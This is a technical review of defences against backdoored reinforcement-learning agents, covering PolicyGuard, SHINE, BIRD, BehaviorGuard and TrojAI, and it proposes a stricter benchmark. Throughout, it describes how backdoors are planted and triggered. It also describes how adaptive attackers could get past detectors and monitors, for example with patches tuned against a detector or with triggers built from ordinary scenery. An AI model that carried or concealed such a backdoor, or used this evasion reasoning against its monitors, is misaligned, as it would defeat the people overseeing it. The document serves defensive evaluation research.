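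The normal steps also seem to have come from clean agents and the triggered steps from backdoored ones, so any general difference in how the two agents play could raise the AUROC. Guo and Huang state that they fitted the models to games played by policies other than the ones they tested, whereas a user would fit the model to the suspect agent's own games. A test closer to real use would compare triggered and normal steps from one backdoored agent, with a model fitted to that agent's clean play.

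### From AUROC to false alarms

AUROC measures only how well the scores rank triggered steps above normal ones. The number of false alarms depends on the threshold the user chooses. Guo and Huang give error rates at a threshold only for Q-Incept, the reward-bounded attack. In Pong, where the AUROC was 0.843, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10.1% of normal ones. In Breakout, where the AUROC was 0.864, it caught 79.6% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 9.7% of normal ones.

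At those rates, a clean game of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms. PolicyGuard only detects suspicious steps, so the user has to decide how to respond. Guo and Huang suggest that the agent could take a safe default action, but at this threshold that would replace about a tenth of a healthy agent's moves. They don't measure how this would affect the agent's score.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms. If games last 200 steps and errors are independent, limiting false alarms to one clean game in 20 would mean flagging only about one normal step in 4,000. The threshold could be looser if false alarms came in clusters.

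The published figures put an upper limit on the share of triggered steps PolicyGuard could catch at such a strict threshold. AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the share of triggered steps caught against the share of normal steps flagged. In Pong, the area under straight lines from (0, 0) through (0.101, 0.753) to (1, 1) is 0.826, which is 0.017 below the reported AUROC. If the curve gets steadily flatter as the threshold loosens, as such curves usually do, PolicyGuard could catch at most 2 × 0.017 / 0.101 = 34% of triggered steps with almost no false alarms. The same calculation gives about 30% for Breakout.

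That might still be useful, because an attack usually lasts for several steps. If PolicyGuard had an independent 34% chance of detecting each of the first four triggered steps, it would detect 81% of attacks within those steps. But neighbouring steps share most of their history, so their scores are probably similar and the real figure is probably lower.

*TMT* (2026) tests backdoor detectors on robots that follow written instructions. Its measure of false alarms is closer to what an operator would experience, because it counts a clean run as a false alarm if any step sets off the detector. Its results also show that a high AUROC does not guarantee a high detection rate. Against one backdoor, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.940 but caught only 4% of triggered runs at the threshold set in advance.

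### Unfamiliar play without a trigger

Like BehaviorGuard, PolicyGuard could mistake unfamiliar play for an attack. Guo and Huang acknowledge that the clean environment may differ from the one where the agent is used, and they tested PolicyGuard only in simulation. When they added random noise to the states, detection held up at magnitudes below 0.2 but fell sharply above that.

*TMT* shows how serious this problem can be for detectors that treat unfamiliarity as a warning sign. One experiment fitted detectors to clean runs of three robot tasks and tested them on seven others. The backdoor redirected the robot to the attacker's goal through a series of actions, each of which looked plausible on its own. Five general anomaly or failure detectors had AUROCs between 0.138 and 0.626. Four scored below 0.5, so they usually rated clean runs of the new tasks as more suspicious than triggered ones.

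When the clean data covered every task, the same five methods scored between 0.731 and 0.985. PolicyGuard wasn't among them, but it relies on the same premise, so its users should collect clean games that cover the opponents and situations the agent will meet.

### A backdoor outside the network

Guo and Huang also tested the hard-coded backdoors that PolicyCleanse failed to detect. In these backdoors, a program switches from an unchanged normal policy to a separate failing one when the trigger appears. The table compares average AUROCs for trained and hard-coded backdoors.

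| Defence and attack family | Trained | Hard-coded |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, patch | 0.714 | 0.500 |
| STRIP, patch | 0.900 | 0.482 |
| SCALE-UP, patch | 0.841 | 0.476 |
| PolicyCleanse, opponent-action | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE, patch | 0.819 | 0.826 |
| SHINE, opponent-action | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard, patch | 0.856 | 0.868 |
| PolicyGuard, opponent-action | 0.859 | 0.878 |

A hard-coded switch gives no partial response to guide a search, which hinders both Neural Cleanse and PolicyCleanse, the reward-guided search by Guo and colleagues. The normal network also has no trained-in shortcut for Neural Cleanse to find. For this test, Guo and Huang used a version of Neural Cleanse that needs only the agent's outputs, and it scored exactly 0.500 in every game.

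STRIP, one of the four failed defences, blends other images into the input and checks whether the agent keeps choosing the same action. It doesn't search for a trigger, though Guo and Huang describe all four defences as optimisation-based. A trained backdoor often survives this blending. But if a hard-coded switch requires an exact match, blending probably damages the patch enough to turn the switch off, and the agent then behaves normally.

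PolicyGuard and SHINE both keep working because they model what the agent does, regardless of the source of the bad actions. PolicyGuard's largest gain was in the ant version of Run to Goal, from 0.766 to 0.827. The hard-coded results are therefore stronger evidence for monitoring behaviour in general than for choosing PolicyGuard over SHINE.

How realistic this setting is depends on how the user gets the agent. Wang and colleagues built such an agent only as a step towards BackdooRL, because a buyer could spot the branch in its program. A buyer can't do that if the agent runs on the seller's server or inside a sealed device. Even users who receive the code may not read it. Vyas and colleagues note that people who download a trained model rarely inspect its architecture. For users who have the code, reading it is a much easier defence against this attack than PolicyGuard.

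### Trigger variations and adaptive attacks

Detection stayed fairly steady for patches from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels and for opponent triggers lasting 5 to 20 steps. Guo and Huang report an AUROC above 0.85 at every trigger length in the ant version of Run to Goal. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.766 in their main results, and they don't explain the difference.

They also tried two adaptive attacks. For the humanoid version of Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, they added noise to the agent's normal actions until the model's uncertainty matched its usual level, then trained a backdoored agent to take these actions when triggered. The backdoor didn't work when they poisoned 40% or less of the training data. At higher rates it began to work, but the agent won fewer games without the trigger, and the model was again uncertain about the triggered steps.

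This is good evidence that starting from the agent's normal actions and adding noise does not hide an attack well from PolicyGuard. A different attacker might look for harmful sequences that the agent already performs in some of its clean games.

In the other attack, on Breakout, Guo and Huang designed a patch to minimise the uncertainty of an existing PolicyGuard model. The attacker trained the agent with this patch, and the defender then fitted a new model, which still reached an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.869 for the ordinary patch. They think the patch was too closely tailored to the old model. An attacker with a copy of the game could fit several models and look for a patch that works against all of them, which would be a harder test.

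PolicyGuard also hasn't been tested on a trigger built from ordinary game elements, such as the missing tile in Breakout that Vyas and colleagues used to defeat the subspace filter. The screen would look almost normal, so PolicyGuard would have to detect the attack mainly from the agent's moves.

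## Other training algorithms and networks

A defence that works against several attacks might still fail on an agent trained in a different way. SHINE, BIRD and the other defences have been tested on agents trained with several algorithms, but the game, the network or the attack usually changed along with the algorithm. Little can therefore be concluded from the results about the effect of the algorithm alone. Each defence's requirements for the agent are easier to work out, and they rule out some agents before any test.

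### The agents behind the results

The table lists the games on which each team tested its defence, followed by the training algorithm and network type where known. A dash means no test.

| Defence | Atari (discrete actions) | StarCraft (discrete actions) | MuJoCo (continuous actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace filter | Breakout; actor-critic | – | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | – | 4 contests |
| Plan2Cleanse | 2 games | – | 2 contests |
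| BIRD | 6 games; actor-critic | QMIX and COMA | 3 contests; network with memory |
| SHINE | 3 games | QMIX on map 2s3z, COMA on map 3m | 3 contests |
| BehaviorGuard | 4 games | QMIX and COMA | 3 contests |
| PolicyGuard | 3 games; PPO; convolutional network | – | 4 contests; SAC or PPO; feed-forward networks and networks with memory |

A convolutional network applies small filters across an image, and a feed-forward network has no memory of earlier steps. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns from stored experience and rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its actions. The entries for BIRD assume the usual settings of TrojDRL and BackdooRL, which Chen and colleagues say they used. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues name the algorithm used to train their Atari or MuJoCo agents.

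Moving from Atari to MuJoCo also changes the inputs, the actions and the kind of trigger, so these results can't isolate an effect of the algorithm. PolicyGuard's MuJoCo agents came from two algorithms and two types of network, but the paper gives one AUROC per game, without breaking it down by algorithm or network.

The same problem affects Guo and Huang's explanation for one of their results. When they added noise to the states, PolicyGuard held up better in Pong and Breakout than in two MuJoCo contests. They suggest this is because PolicyGuard's own model processes Atari images with a convolutional network, which tolerates noise better than the feed-forward network it uses for MuJoCo. That may be right, but noise of a given size could also do more damage to a short list of joint positions than to an image.

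PolicyGuard's Atari tests may mix two training algorithms within a single game. Guo and Huang state that they trained all their Atari agents with PPO, but also that they took the clean ones from a public collection whose name refers to A3C, an older actor-critic algorithm. If the clean agents were trained with A3C and the backdoored ones with PPO, part of the AUROC could reflect the different playing styles the two algorithms produce.

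### QMIX and COMA in StarCraft

The StarCraft tests in the SHINE paper come closest to changing only the training algorithm, but the map and team size also differed. The QMIX team played on map 2s3z with five units, and the COMA team played on map 3m with three. Under attack, the QMIX team won 19.6% of its battles and the COMA team won 62.0%. SHINE's recovery ratio was 0.99 for QMIX and 0.88 for COMA.

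These results don't show that SHINE works better on QMIX, because the map, the number of units and the strength of the attack also differ. SHINE also used a different kind of value estimate for each algorithm. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the reported spread of 1.2 points in the COMA result would shift its ratio by only about 0.03.

The other two papers with StarCraft results show a small difference in the opposite direction. The table shows by how many percentage points the attack lowered each team's win rate, along with the recovery ratios.

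| Defence | Loss, QMIX | Loss, COMA | Ratio, QMIX | Ratio, COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | 80.0 | 34.3 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| BIRD | 67.9 | 91.7 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| BehaviorGuard | 77.2 | 59.4 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Neither algorithm is consistently more vulnerable to the attack or easier to repair. The BehaviorGuard paper and the main BIRD paper don't name their maps, so the maps may also differ in these comparisons.

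### Agents that don't output probabilities

Some agents choose actions without assigning them probabilities. A deterministic policy for a robot arm, for example, outputs one set of joint movements for each state. BehaviorGuard computes its drift score from a probability for each of $K$ separate actions, so it can't monitor such an agent directly.

A user could divide the possible movements into $K$ bins, giving the chosen bin a probability of 1 and the others 0. If the agent uses bin $k$ in a fraction $q_k$ of clean steps, the average probability of that bin is $q_k$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{q_k(1-q_k)}$. A step that falls into bin $j$ then has a drift score of

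$$\frac12\Big[\frac{1-q_j}{q_j}+\sum_{k\neq j}\frac{q_k}{1-q_k}\Big].$$

If the agent uses ten bins equally often, every step scores 5. If it uses one bin in only 1% of clean steps, a step in that bin scores at least 49.5. For a deterministic agent, the score therefore measures only how rare a movement is, and a backdoor that used common movements at the wrong moments would not raise it. The number of bins is also a problem, because a humanoid's action has 17 parts, and splitting each into just two bins gives 131,072 combinations.

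Agents trained by QMIX don't output probabilities either. Each agent estimates the value of every action and takes the one with the highest estimate. A common way to turn values into probabilities is the softmax function, which has an adjustable temperature. Two actions valued at 2 and 1 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at a temperature of 0.1. The drift scores would then depend on the temperature the user chooses. Yu and colleagues report good results for QMIX but don't explain how they obtained the probabilities.

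SHINE and BIRD need probabilities for a different reason. Both limit retraining by the KL divergence between the old and new policies. For two deterministic policies, that divergence is zero if they choose the same action and infinite if they don't, so any finite limit would forbid all change. One solution is to add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each movement. If the old policy's average movement is $\mu$ and the new one's is $\hat\mu$, the divergence becomes

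$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{(\mu-\hat\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

SHINE's default KL limit of 0.01 then allows a typical change of about $0.14\sigma$, so with very little noise, retraining could hardly change the agent, and with a lot of noise, the limit would no longer protect ordinary play. Yuan and colleagues retrained their QMIX team with QMIX itself, but they don't explain how the KL limits apply to agents that always take the action with the highest value.

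SHINE's search for the trigger is less restrictive. For continuous actions, it compares the agent's movement before and after masking, which also works for a deterministic policy. The Atari version of Plan2Cleanse, however, relies on discrete actions, because it searches for the one part of the screen that changes the agent's action when painted over. With continuous actions, painting over almost any part would change the movement slightly, so a user would have to decide how large a change counts.

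PolicyGuard, the subspace filter and the searches for opponent actions don't need probabilities, so they can handle deterministic agents without such workarounds.

### Parts that a seller may leave out

BIRD needs a value network, but some training methods never produce one. Imitation learning, for example, trains an agent to copy recorded behaviour and needs no estimate of future reward. BIRD can't search for triggers in such an agent unless the user trains a value network separately.

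SHINE has a similar problem with teams. QMIX's mixing network and COMA's central value function are useful only during training, so a seller could deliver the agents without them. SHINE could still search for the trigger in a QMIX team, because each agent acts on its own value estimates. However, the user would have to train a new mixing network before retraining the team. For COMA, even the search relies on the missing central value function.

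An agent trained under safety limits may have two value networks, one for rewards and one for costs. *PNAct*, which attacks such agents, trains both. The attack does not change rewards, so BIRD's usual search would find nothing. But the cost network learns from games in which the trigger leads to real safety violations, so it may predict high costs when the trigger is present. A search for inputs that raise the predicted cost could therefore find the trigger, though it could also find harmless changes that only make a hazard look closer. Nobody appears to have tested such a search.

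SHINE and BIRD also require access to the policy network's weights, because SHINE uses gradients to learn its mask and BIRD resets individual neurons. BIRD's trigger search needs only the outputs of the policy and value networks, so a buyer could in principle check an agent through an online service that returned both. Removing the backdoor would still require the weights. BehaviorGuard can run on an online service that returns action probabilities.

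Chen, Chin and colleagues designed Plan2Cleanse to need only a simulator and the agent's responses. PolicyGuard also works without access to the agent's network, but its model learns by predicting the final reward of each game. The user therefore needs a reward, or at least a record of success or failure, for each clean game, although monitoring uses only states and actions.

A defence that is compatible with an agent's training algorithm may still fail if the backdoor is added after training. In July 2025, Vyas and colleagues reported that such a backdoor evaded both BIRD and SHINE.

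### Agents with memory

These defences have been tested on recurrent agents, which remember earlier steps. The agents BackdooRL usually attacks are recurrent, as were some of those in the PolicyGuard tests. But none of these papers isolates the effect of memory by comparing otherwise similar agents with and without it.

SHINE could miss triggers in agents with memory because it masks one state at a time. If an agent is still reacting to something it saw ten steps ago, masking the current state may hardly change its action. The result also depends on what the network's memory contains when it receives the masked state, which Yuan and colleagues don't specify. Their opponent-action triggers lasted for a few steps, so the trigger was probably still visible in many of the states SHINE examined.

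The subspace filter handles agents with memory more easily. It processes every observation before the agent receives it, so a trigger that the filter removes never enters the agent's memory.

Plan2Cleanse needs more queries to replan if the agent has memory and runs on a seller's server that can't save and restore that memory. Each simulated future has to start with the agent's current memory, so the defender has to replay the whole game so far before each simulation. At step 200, running 400 simulations would take 80,000 extra queries for a single decision.

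The main experiments on SHINE, BIRD, BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard include no results for transformer policies, which read a long series of past observations at once. A transformer that reads the last 100 Atari frames would take in 705,600 pixels, 25 times as many as the usual four frames. SHINE's mask would need 25 times as many entries, and the subspace filter's guarantee would require 25 times as many clean observations. Filtering each frame separately would avoid the need for extra observations, but the filter could then miss a trigger made of individually normal frames in an unusual order.

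### How attacks transfer between algorithms

Researchers who study attacks have compared training algorithms more directly. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested four attacks on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser distance sensor. They trained the robot's policies with PPO and with TRPO, an older algorithm that directly limits the KL divergence between successive policies. They kept the task, the network and the amount of poisoned training data the same. The table shows how often the robot carried out the attacker's chosen behaviour after seeing the trigger. BadRL and SleeperNets are patch attacks from 2024.

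| Attack | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 11.9% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 83.5% | 76.3% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the generally lower success rates under TRPO to the algorithm's robustness, but TrojDRL had a higher success rate under TRPO. Some of these differences may be due to chance. If each figure came from 100 runs, TrojDRL's 9.4-point gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

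The attacks rank in the same order under both algorithms, but the gaps between them differ. BadRL leads TrojDRL by 22.5 points under PPO and by 2.6 under TRPO. Comparisons between defences could be just as sensitive to the algorithm, so a defence with a clear lead on PPO agents might have almost none on agents trained another way. PPO and TRPO are similar, and algorithms that differ more could produce larger changes.

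Huang and colleagues describe SleeperNets as an efficient attack across reinforcement-learning algorithms, but it had the lowest success rate on the robot under both algorithms. Evidently, an attack that transfers between algorithms in simulation won't necessarily transfer to a real robot.

*PNAct* provides weaker evidence of transfer, although it covers three algorithms. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag are versions of PPO and TRPO that penalise the agent for exceeding a cost limit, and RCPO serves the same purpose. *PNAct* used these algorithms only to train the safe policies that the backdoored agent learned to imitate when no trigger was present. The backdoored agent itself was always trained the same way, so the results show that the attack can copy different kinds of safe behaviour, but not that it works under different training algorithms.

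The attack met all of the paper's criteria in 40 of 45 combinations of three tasks, three safe algorithms and five training schedules. The agent had to exceed the cost limit of 25 when triggered, stay within it otherwise, and earn at least as much reward with the trigger as without it. The attack met these criteria in 14 of 15 combinations for PPO-Lag, 14 for TRPO-Lag and 12 for RCPO.

Those counts make the results look clearer than they are. In one successful PPO-Lag setting, the average cost was 24.99 without the trigger and 25.78 with it. Each average comes from 100 games with a spread of about 30, giving a standard error of around 3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. One of the RCPO failures was equally marginal, with an untriggered cost of 25.59. In other settings the trigger roughly doubled the cost, so the attack clearly works in many cases, but the counts aren't enough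 to show that RCPO is harder to attack.

Neither paper tests a defence, but the robot results suggest that the same attack can do different amounts of damage under different algorithms. A defended agent might therefore score higher under one algorithm only because the attack was weaker there.

### Recorded data and physical robots

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded experience, without letting it try actions itself. Yu and colleagues cite BAFFLE, a 2024 attack that hides backdoors in such datasets, but don't test BehaviorGuard against it. The main experiments on SHINE, BIRD and PolicyGuard don't cover offline reinforcement learning either.

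People often train agents offline because trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. SHINE and BIRD would be hard to use in those cases, since both retrain the agent by letting it act. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse would also need a simulator that the user may not have. BehaviorGuard, PolicyGuard and the subspace filter suit offline-trained agents better because they need only clean recordings of the agent acting. The training data can't simply replace those recordings, since it may show other agents' behaviour and may contain the trigger.

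Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. *TMT* tested general anomaly detectors on such robots, but the main experiments on SHINE, BIRD, BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard include no models of this kind. BehaviorGuard might work for models that choose among discrete action codes, each with its own probability. For models that generate continuous movements, it would face the same difficulty as with a deterministic robot arm.

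All the experiments on these four defences also took place in simulation. Guo and Huang acknowledge that real robots have noisy sensors, incomplete views and changing conditions, and that PolicyGuard's uncertainty score may not remain reliable under those conditions. TrojDRL's results suggest that attacks also perform differently on real robots. Its trigger worked 99% to 100% of the time in targeted Atari tests but in fewer than half of the TurtleBot3 trials, although the Atari figure counts single actions and the TurtleBot3 figure counts whole trials. Recovery ratios measured on a real robot could therefore be noisier.

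Collecting clean data would also take much longer. The TurtleBot3's laser sensor completes about seven scans a second. At one decision per scan, the 20,000 episodes of 200 steps that Guo and Huang used to fit PolicyGuard would take about 160 hours of driving. BehaviorGuard's 1,000 calibration episodes would take up to 20 hours at the robot's limit of 500 steps each. A user could instead collect the data in a simulator, where Huang and colleagues trained their policies, but either monitor might then flag ordinary differences between the simulator and the real world as signs of a backdoor.

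## A test that would show generality across attacks

To show that a defence works across attacks, a team would have to fix all the defence's settings and then run it on attacks and training algorithms that its designers had not used. No published test of SHINE, BIRD, BehaviorGuard or the other defences does all of this, though several do parts of it. The closest precedent is TrojAI, a US government research programme that began in 2020 and tested backdoor detectors on models the entrants couldn't see.

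### What the defence claims and what it needs

The team should first specify what the defence is meant to do. It might label agents as backdoored, raise an alarm during play or restore the agent's score, and success at one doesn't imply success at another. On Ant, for example, Plan2Cleanse found triggers far more often than PolicyCleanse but protected the agent less well.

The team should also list everything the defence needs, because this determines which agents the claim covers. One starting point is the Plan2Cleanse paper by Chen, Chin and colleagues, which compares nine defences by whether they need the network's weights, clean data or retraining. These categories are too coarse for a test, though. They leave out a simulator, which Plan2Cleanse needs, and a value network, which BIRD needs. One of the nine, a 2023 method by Acharya and colleagues, learns from a labelled collection of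 clean and backdoored agents. Few buyers have such a collection, but the comparison lists the method only as needing clean data.

If a defence can't run on an agent it is supposed to cover, the team should include that in its results. Leaving the agent out would make the defence look more general than it is.

### Attacks chosen by the assumptions they break

The number of attacks in a test matters less than how much they differ. A defence that assumes a small, fixed patch can handle both a circular patch and a triangular one, even though they count as two attacks. Each attack family should therefore break a particular assumption that defences make. Four families would cover much of the disagreement between the published results.

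| Attack family | Assumption it breaks | Defence most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, inflated training rewards | None of the main ones | – |
| Fixed patch, bounded training rewards | The value network overrates the trigger | BIRD |
| Pattern spread over several steps | One state contains the whole trigger | SHINE |
| Movements by others in the game | The trigger lies outside normal observations | Subspace filter |

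The two patch families can share a patch, so any difference between their results comes from how the attacker planted the backdoor. Other families could target other defences. A hard-coded switch provides no reward signal to guide reward-based searches, and short bursts of bad behaviour fall below BehaviorGuard's five-step requirement.

### Tuning on one family and freezing every setting

The team should tune the defence on one combination of attack and training algorithm, such as ordinary patch attacks on PPO agents, and then keep the same settings for every other combination. If the team adjusted the settings for each new attack, a good result might depend on choices that a user couldn't make without knowing the attack.

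A frozen setting can still vary between agents if a written rule determines it. BehaviorGuard's main thresholds are percentiles of clean scores, so a program can calculate them for any agent. BIRD would need a similar rule for the number of neurons it resets, which Chen and colleagues chose separately for each policy.

TrojAI shows how to enforce this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that entrants submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran offline on hidden models. So entrants couldn't inspect a puzzling model by eye or adjust a threshold partway through the test.

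However, entrants could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they might have gradually tuned their detectors to the hidden test models. NIST therefore kept a further holdout set. In the image-classification round where the organisers checked for this, detectors often did better on the public training models than on the test models. They did not do much better on the test models than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had apparently caused little overfitting.

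### TrojAI's reinforcement-learning rounds

TrojAI ran four rounds on reinforcement-learning agents. About half of the models it built across the whole programme had backdoors. The table gives the average AUROC of the detectors that met the organisers' quality threshold. A dash means Reese and colleagues' analysis of these rounds gives no figure.

| Task | Trigger | Training algorithm | Test agents | Detectors | AUROC |
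|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Altered observation values | PPO | 238 | – | – |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Cross of lava squares | PPO | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory | Pattern of wall colours | PPO | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium | Movements of bystanders | Off-policy actor-critic | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the end. The trigger makes it choose the other one. In Safety Gymnasium, a wheeled robot drives to a target while other objects move around. If these objects flank or follow it in a particular formation, the robot heads for an obstacle instead.

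These are strong results on hidden agents, and the triggers include ordinary scenery and movement as well as altered observations. But the averages leave out the weaker entries, so they describe the performance of good detectors rather than typical ones.

The rounds also didn't hold out the attack family. Entrants received training agents with the same task and kind of trigger as the test agents, so they could build a new detector for each round. The number of training agents provided varied. Majurski (2023) announced in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* that entrants in that round would start with a single example agent and receive more later.

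TrojAI's image-classifier rounds are a better precedent for testing on held-out attacks. The organisers took detectors from three rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in the round they were built for and poorly in both others. Another team's detectors became more general with each round, and its last ones did well on two rounds and reasonably on the third. High scores in one round therefore didn't guarantee success in others, but detectors could improve when their designers saw more variety.

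An average can also hide individual failures. In Colorful Memory, the detectors were right 29% of the time on one wall pattern and 88% on the rest. The 29% comes from a single agent, which 5 of the 17 detectors classified correctly. The pattern may have been hard to detect, or that agent may have been unusual in some other way. Finding out would require testing several agents with the same pattern.

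TrojAI's organisers first scored detectors with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and teams responded by spending time adjusting their probabilities. The organisers then switched to AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector could score well under every attack and still need a different threshold for each. A test of frozen settings therefore has to score the detector's yes-or-no decisions as well.

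### Every attack with every algorithm, in the same game

A test of generality should include each attack family on agents from each training algorithm, all in one game and with the same network. TrojAI didn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the task, because the only round that used an algorithm other than PPO also used a different task. The StarCraft tests of SHINE have a similar problem, since the QMIX and COMA teams played on different maps.

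Holding the network fixed is also important. NIST varied network size within the Safety Gymnasium round, with 40 test agents in each group. Detectors were right 95% of the time on agents with the small depth setting and 84% of the time on those with the default depth. A team that changed both the algorithm and the network could easily mistake a gap of this size for an effect of the algorithm.

A modified Safety Gymnasium task could accommodate all four families. The attacker could alter a few of the robot's distance readings, spread such changes over several steps, or control the bystanders' movements. Limiting each of the two wheels to three speeds would give nine separate actions, so BehaviorGuard could calculate its drift score. PPO, SAC and DQN would be suitable algorithms; DQN learns the value of each action and has no separate policy network. Team attacks would need a separate comparison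 of QMIX and COMA on the same StarCraft map.

If the team tunes only on ordinary patches and PPO, one of the twelve combinations is familiar, two change only the algorithm, three change only the attack, and six change both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recovery ratio is 0.95 in the familiar case, 0.90 when only the algorithm changes, to DQN, and 0.85 when only the attack changes, to bystander triggers. If the two drops added up, the ratio for DQN agents with bystander triggers would be 0.80. A ratio of 0.40 would reveal a problem specific to that combination, which testing attacks and algorithms separately would miss.

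### Checking that the attacks work

Before running any defence, the team should confirm that each backdoor works, because a weak attack may make a defence look successful. Yuan et al. and Chen et al. both tried triggers that moved, but these barely hurt the agent. A defence's result against such a trigger should count as missing, not as a pass.

In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) set performance criteria for the agents they trained in the four TrojAI environments. A backdoored LavaWorld agent had to reach the goal in more than 98% of clean games and enter the lava in more than 95% of triggered ones. In Randomized LavaWorld, they required at least 90% on both measures, and most of the agents they trained with various triggers and networks did not meet that requirement.

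Colorful Memory also tested its triggers on clean agents to check that the triggers don't cause failure by themselves. Clean agents chose the wrong object in 2% to 5% of triggered games, compared with 100% for the backdoored agents. The same check would have flagged a problem in SHINE's Breakout test, because the patch hurt a clean agent more than the backdoored one.

Strict criteria remove weaker backdoors, which might be harder to find. In a TrojAI round on language models, four detectors had a perfect AUROC on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their scores varied widely and the worst was close to chance. The team should therefore set a minimum level of damage that would matter to a user, include some backdoors just above it, and report the results on those separately.

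### Controls

Each control rules out a different explanation for a good result:

- **Clean agents** show how often the defence raises false alarms and how much it harms ordinary play. Some of them should be mediocre, because TrojAI's detectors often mistook ordinary errors for backdoors.
- **Direct retraining**, with the same computing budget, shows how much of a recovery comes from extra training alone.
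- **Random search**, with the same number of games, shows whether a method that looks for trigger movements does better than chance. On Ant, PolicyCleanse hardly did.

The team should run these controls in every combination, since their results vary too, as those of direct retraining did across SHINE's Atari tests.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Testing a defence on held-out attacks shows whether it copes with unfamiliar attacks, but not whether it survives an attacker who is trying to defeat it. Researchers studying adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a trained network fail, have dealt with this problem for years, and their advice applies here with little change.

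*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence has been completely specified. Any later change to the defence requires a new adaptive attack. The adaptive test of PolicyGuard in Breakout didn't fully meet this standard, because the defender fitted a new model after the attacker designed the patch.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that existing attacks with their usual settings aren't enough, because their designers tuned them against older defences. It also warns that attacks often fail because researchers make a correctable mistake in applying them. This risk is greater when a defence's designers also build the attack, since they have little reason to keep improving it once it fails. A separate team should build the adaptive attack, and it should have the code, the frozen settings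 and enough time to try several approaches.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how a team studied thirteen published defences, including their source code, formed hypotheses about how each might fail and built attacks to test them. Some of the defences failed in similar ways. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns malicious instructions hidden in text that a language model reads, notes that many academic evaluations still use attacks that don't adapt to the defence.

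Another team should then repeat the main test, training its own agents from the written description. Rerunning the original code on the original agents would catch scoring errors, but it wouldn't show whether the result depends on an unreported training detail. The failed attempt to reproduce SHINE's Atari results shows why an independent repeat matters. Shared agents would still help to find the cause of any disagreement between the results. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) lists the holdout agents from Randomized LavaWorld as available, so other teams can use them for this, although they no longer count as unseen.

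### How many policies are enough

Most published tests use too few policies to support strong claims about detection. In the COMA scenario, BIRD caught all five backdoored policies. If its true detection rate is $p$, the chance of catching five out of five is $p^5$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p=0.05^{1/5}\approx0.55.$$

Catching five out of five backdoored policies shows, with 95% confidence, only that a detector's true detection rate is above about 55%. A detector with a 55% rate would catch all five about one time in 20.

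| Backdoored policies, all caught | True rate is above |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 59 | 95% |

To support a detection rate of 95%, a team needs to test 59 policies with no misses, or 93 with one miss. PolicyCleanse came close in its original test, where it detected 50 out of 50 in each game.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. In Q*bert, BIRD's F1 score corresponds to one false alarm among five clean policies, which is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate as high as 66%.

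Playing more games with each policy doesn't solve this problem, because it makes that policy's score more precise without showing how well the defence would work on other policies. If recovery ratios vary between policies with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% margin of error for the average is about 0.37 with three policies, 0.19 with five and 0.07 with 20.

Chen and colleagues compared BIRD with the other defences using paired t-tests and found p-values below 0.001 in every scenario. This is good evidence that BIRD beat those defences on the attacks tested, but the tests don't measure how BIRD would do on another attack.

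### Why the worst case matters

In the four-attack comparison by Yu and colleagues, SHINE's average recovery ratio is 0.88 and BIRD's is 0.77. Both do worst against reward-bounded attacks, at 0.72 and 0.64 respectively. BehaviorGuard averages 1.02, and its worst result is 0.95.

The average predicts a user's typical outcome only if attackers use the four kinds of attack equally often, whatever the defence. An attacker who expects SHINE can choose the reward-bounded attack every time, and the user then gets 0.72. Attackers can often guess the defence, or test their backdoor against several published ones before releasing the agent.

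SHINE's average is also raised by its ratio of 1.07 on ordinary attacks. Improving an agent beyond its original level doesn't compensate for failing to protect it from another kind of attack. Capping the ratio for each kind of attack at 1 lowers SHINE's average to 0.86.

Even the lowest of the four averages may overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker can choose a different attack for each game. Suppose one attack leaves ratios of 0.9 and 0.5 in two games, and another leaves 0.5 and 0.9. Each attack averages 0.7, but an attacker who picks the stronger one for each game lowers the average to 0.5. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* similarly recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it.

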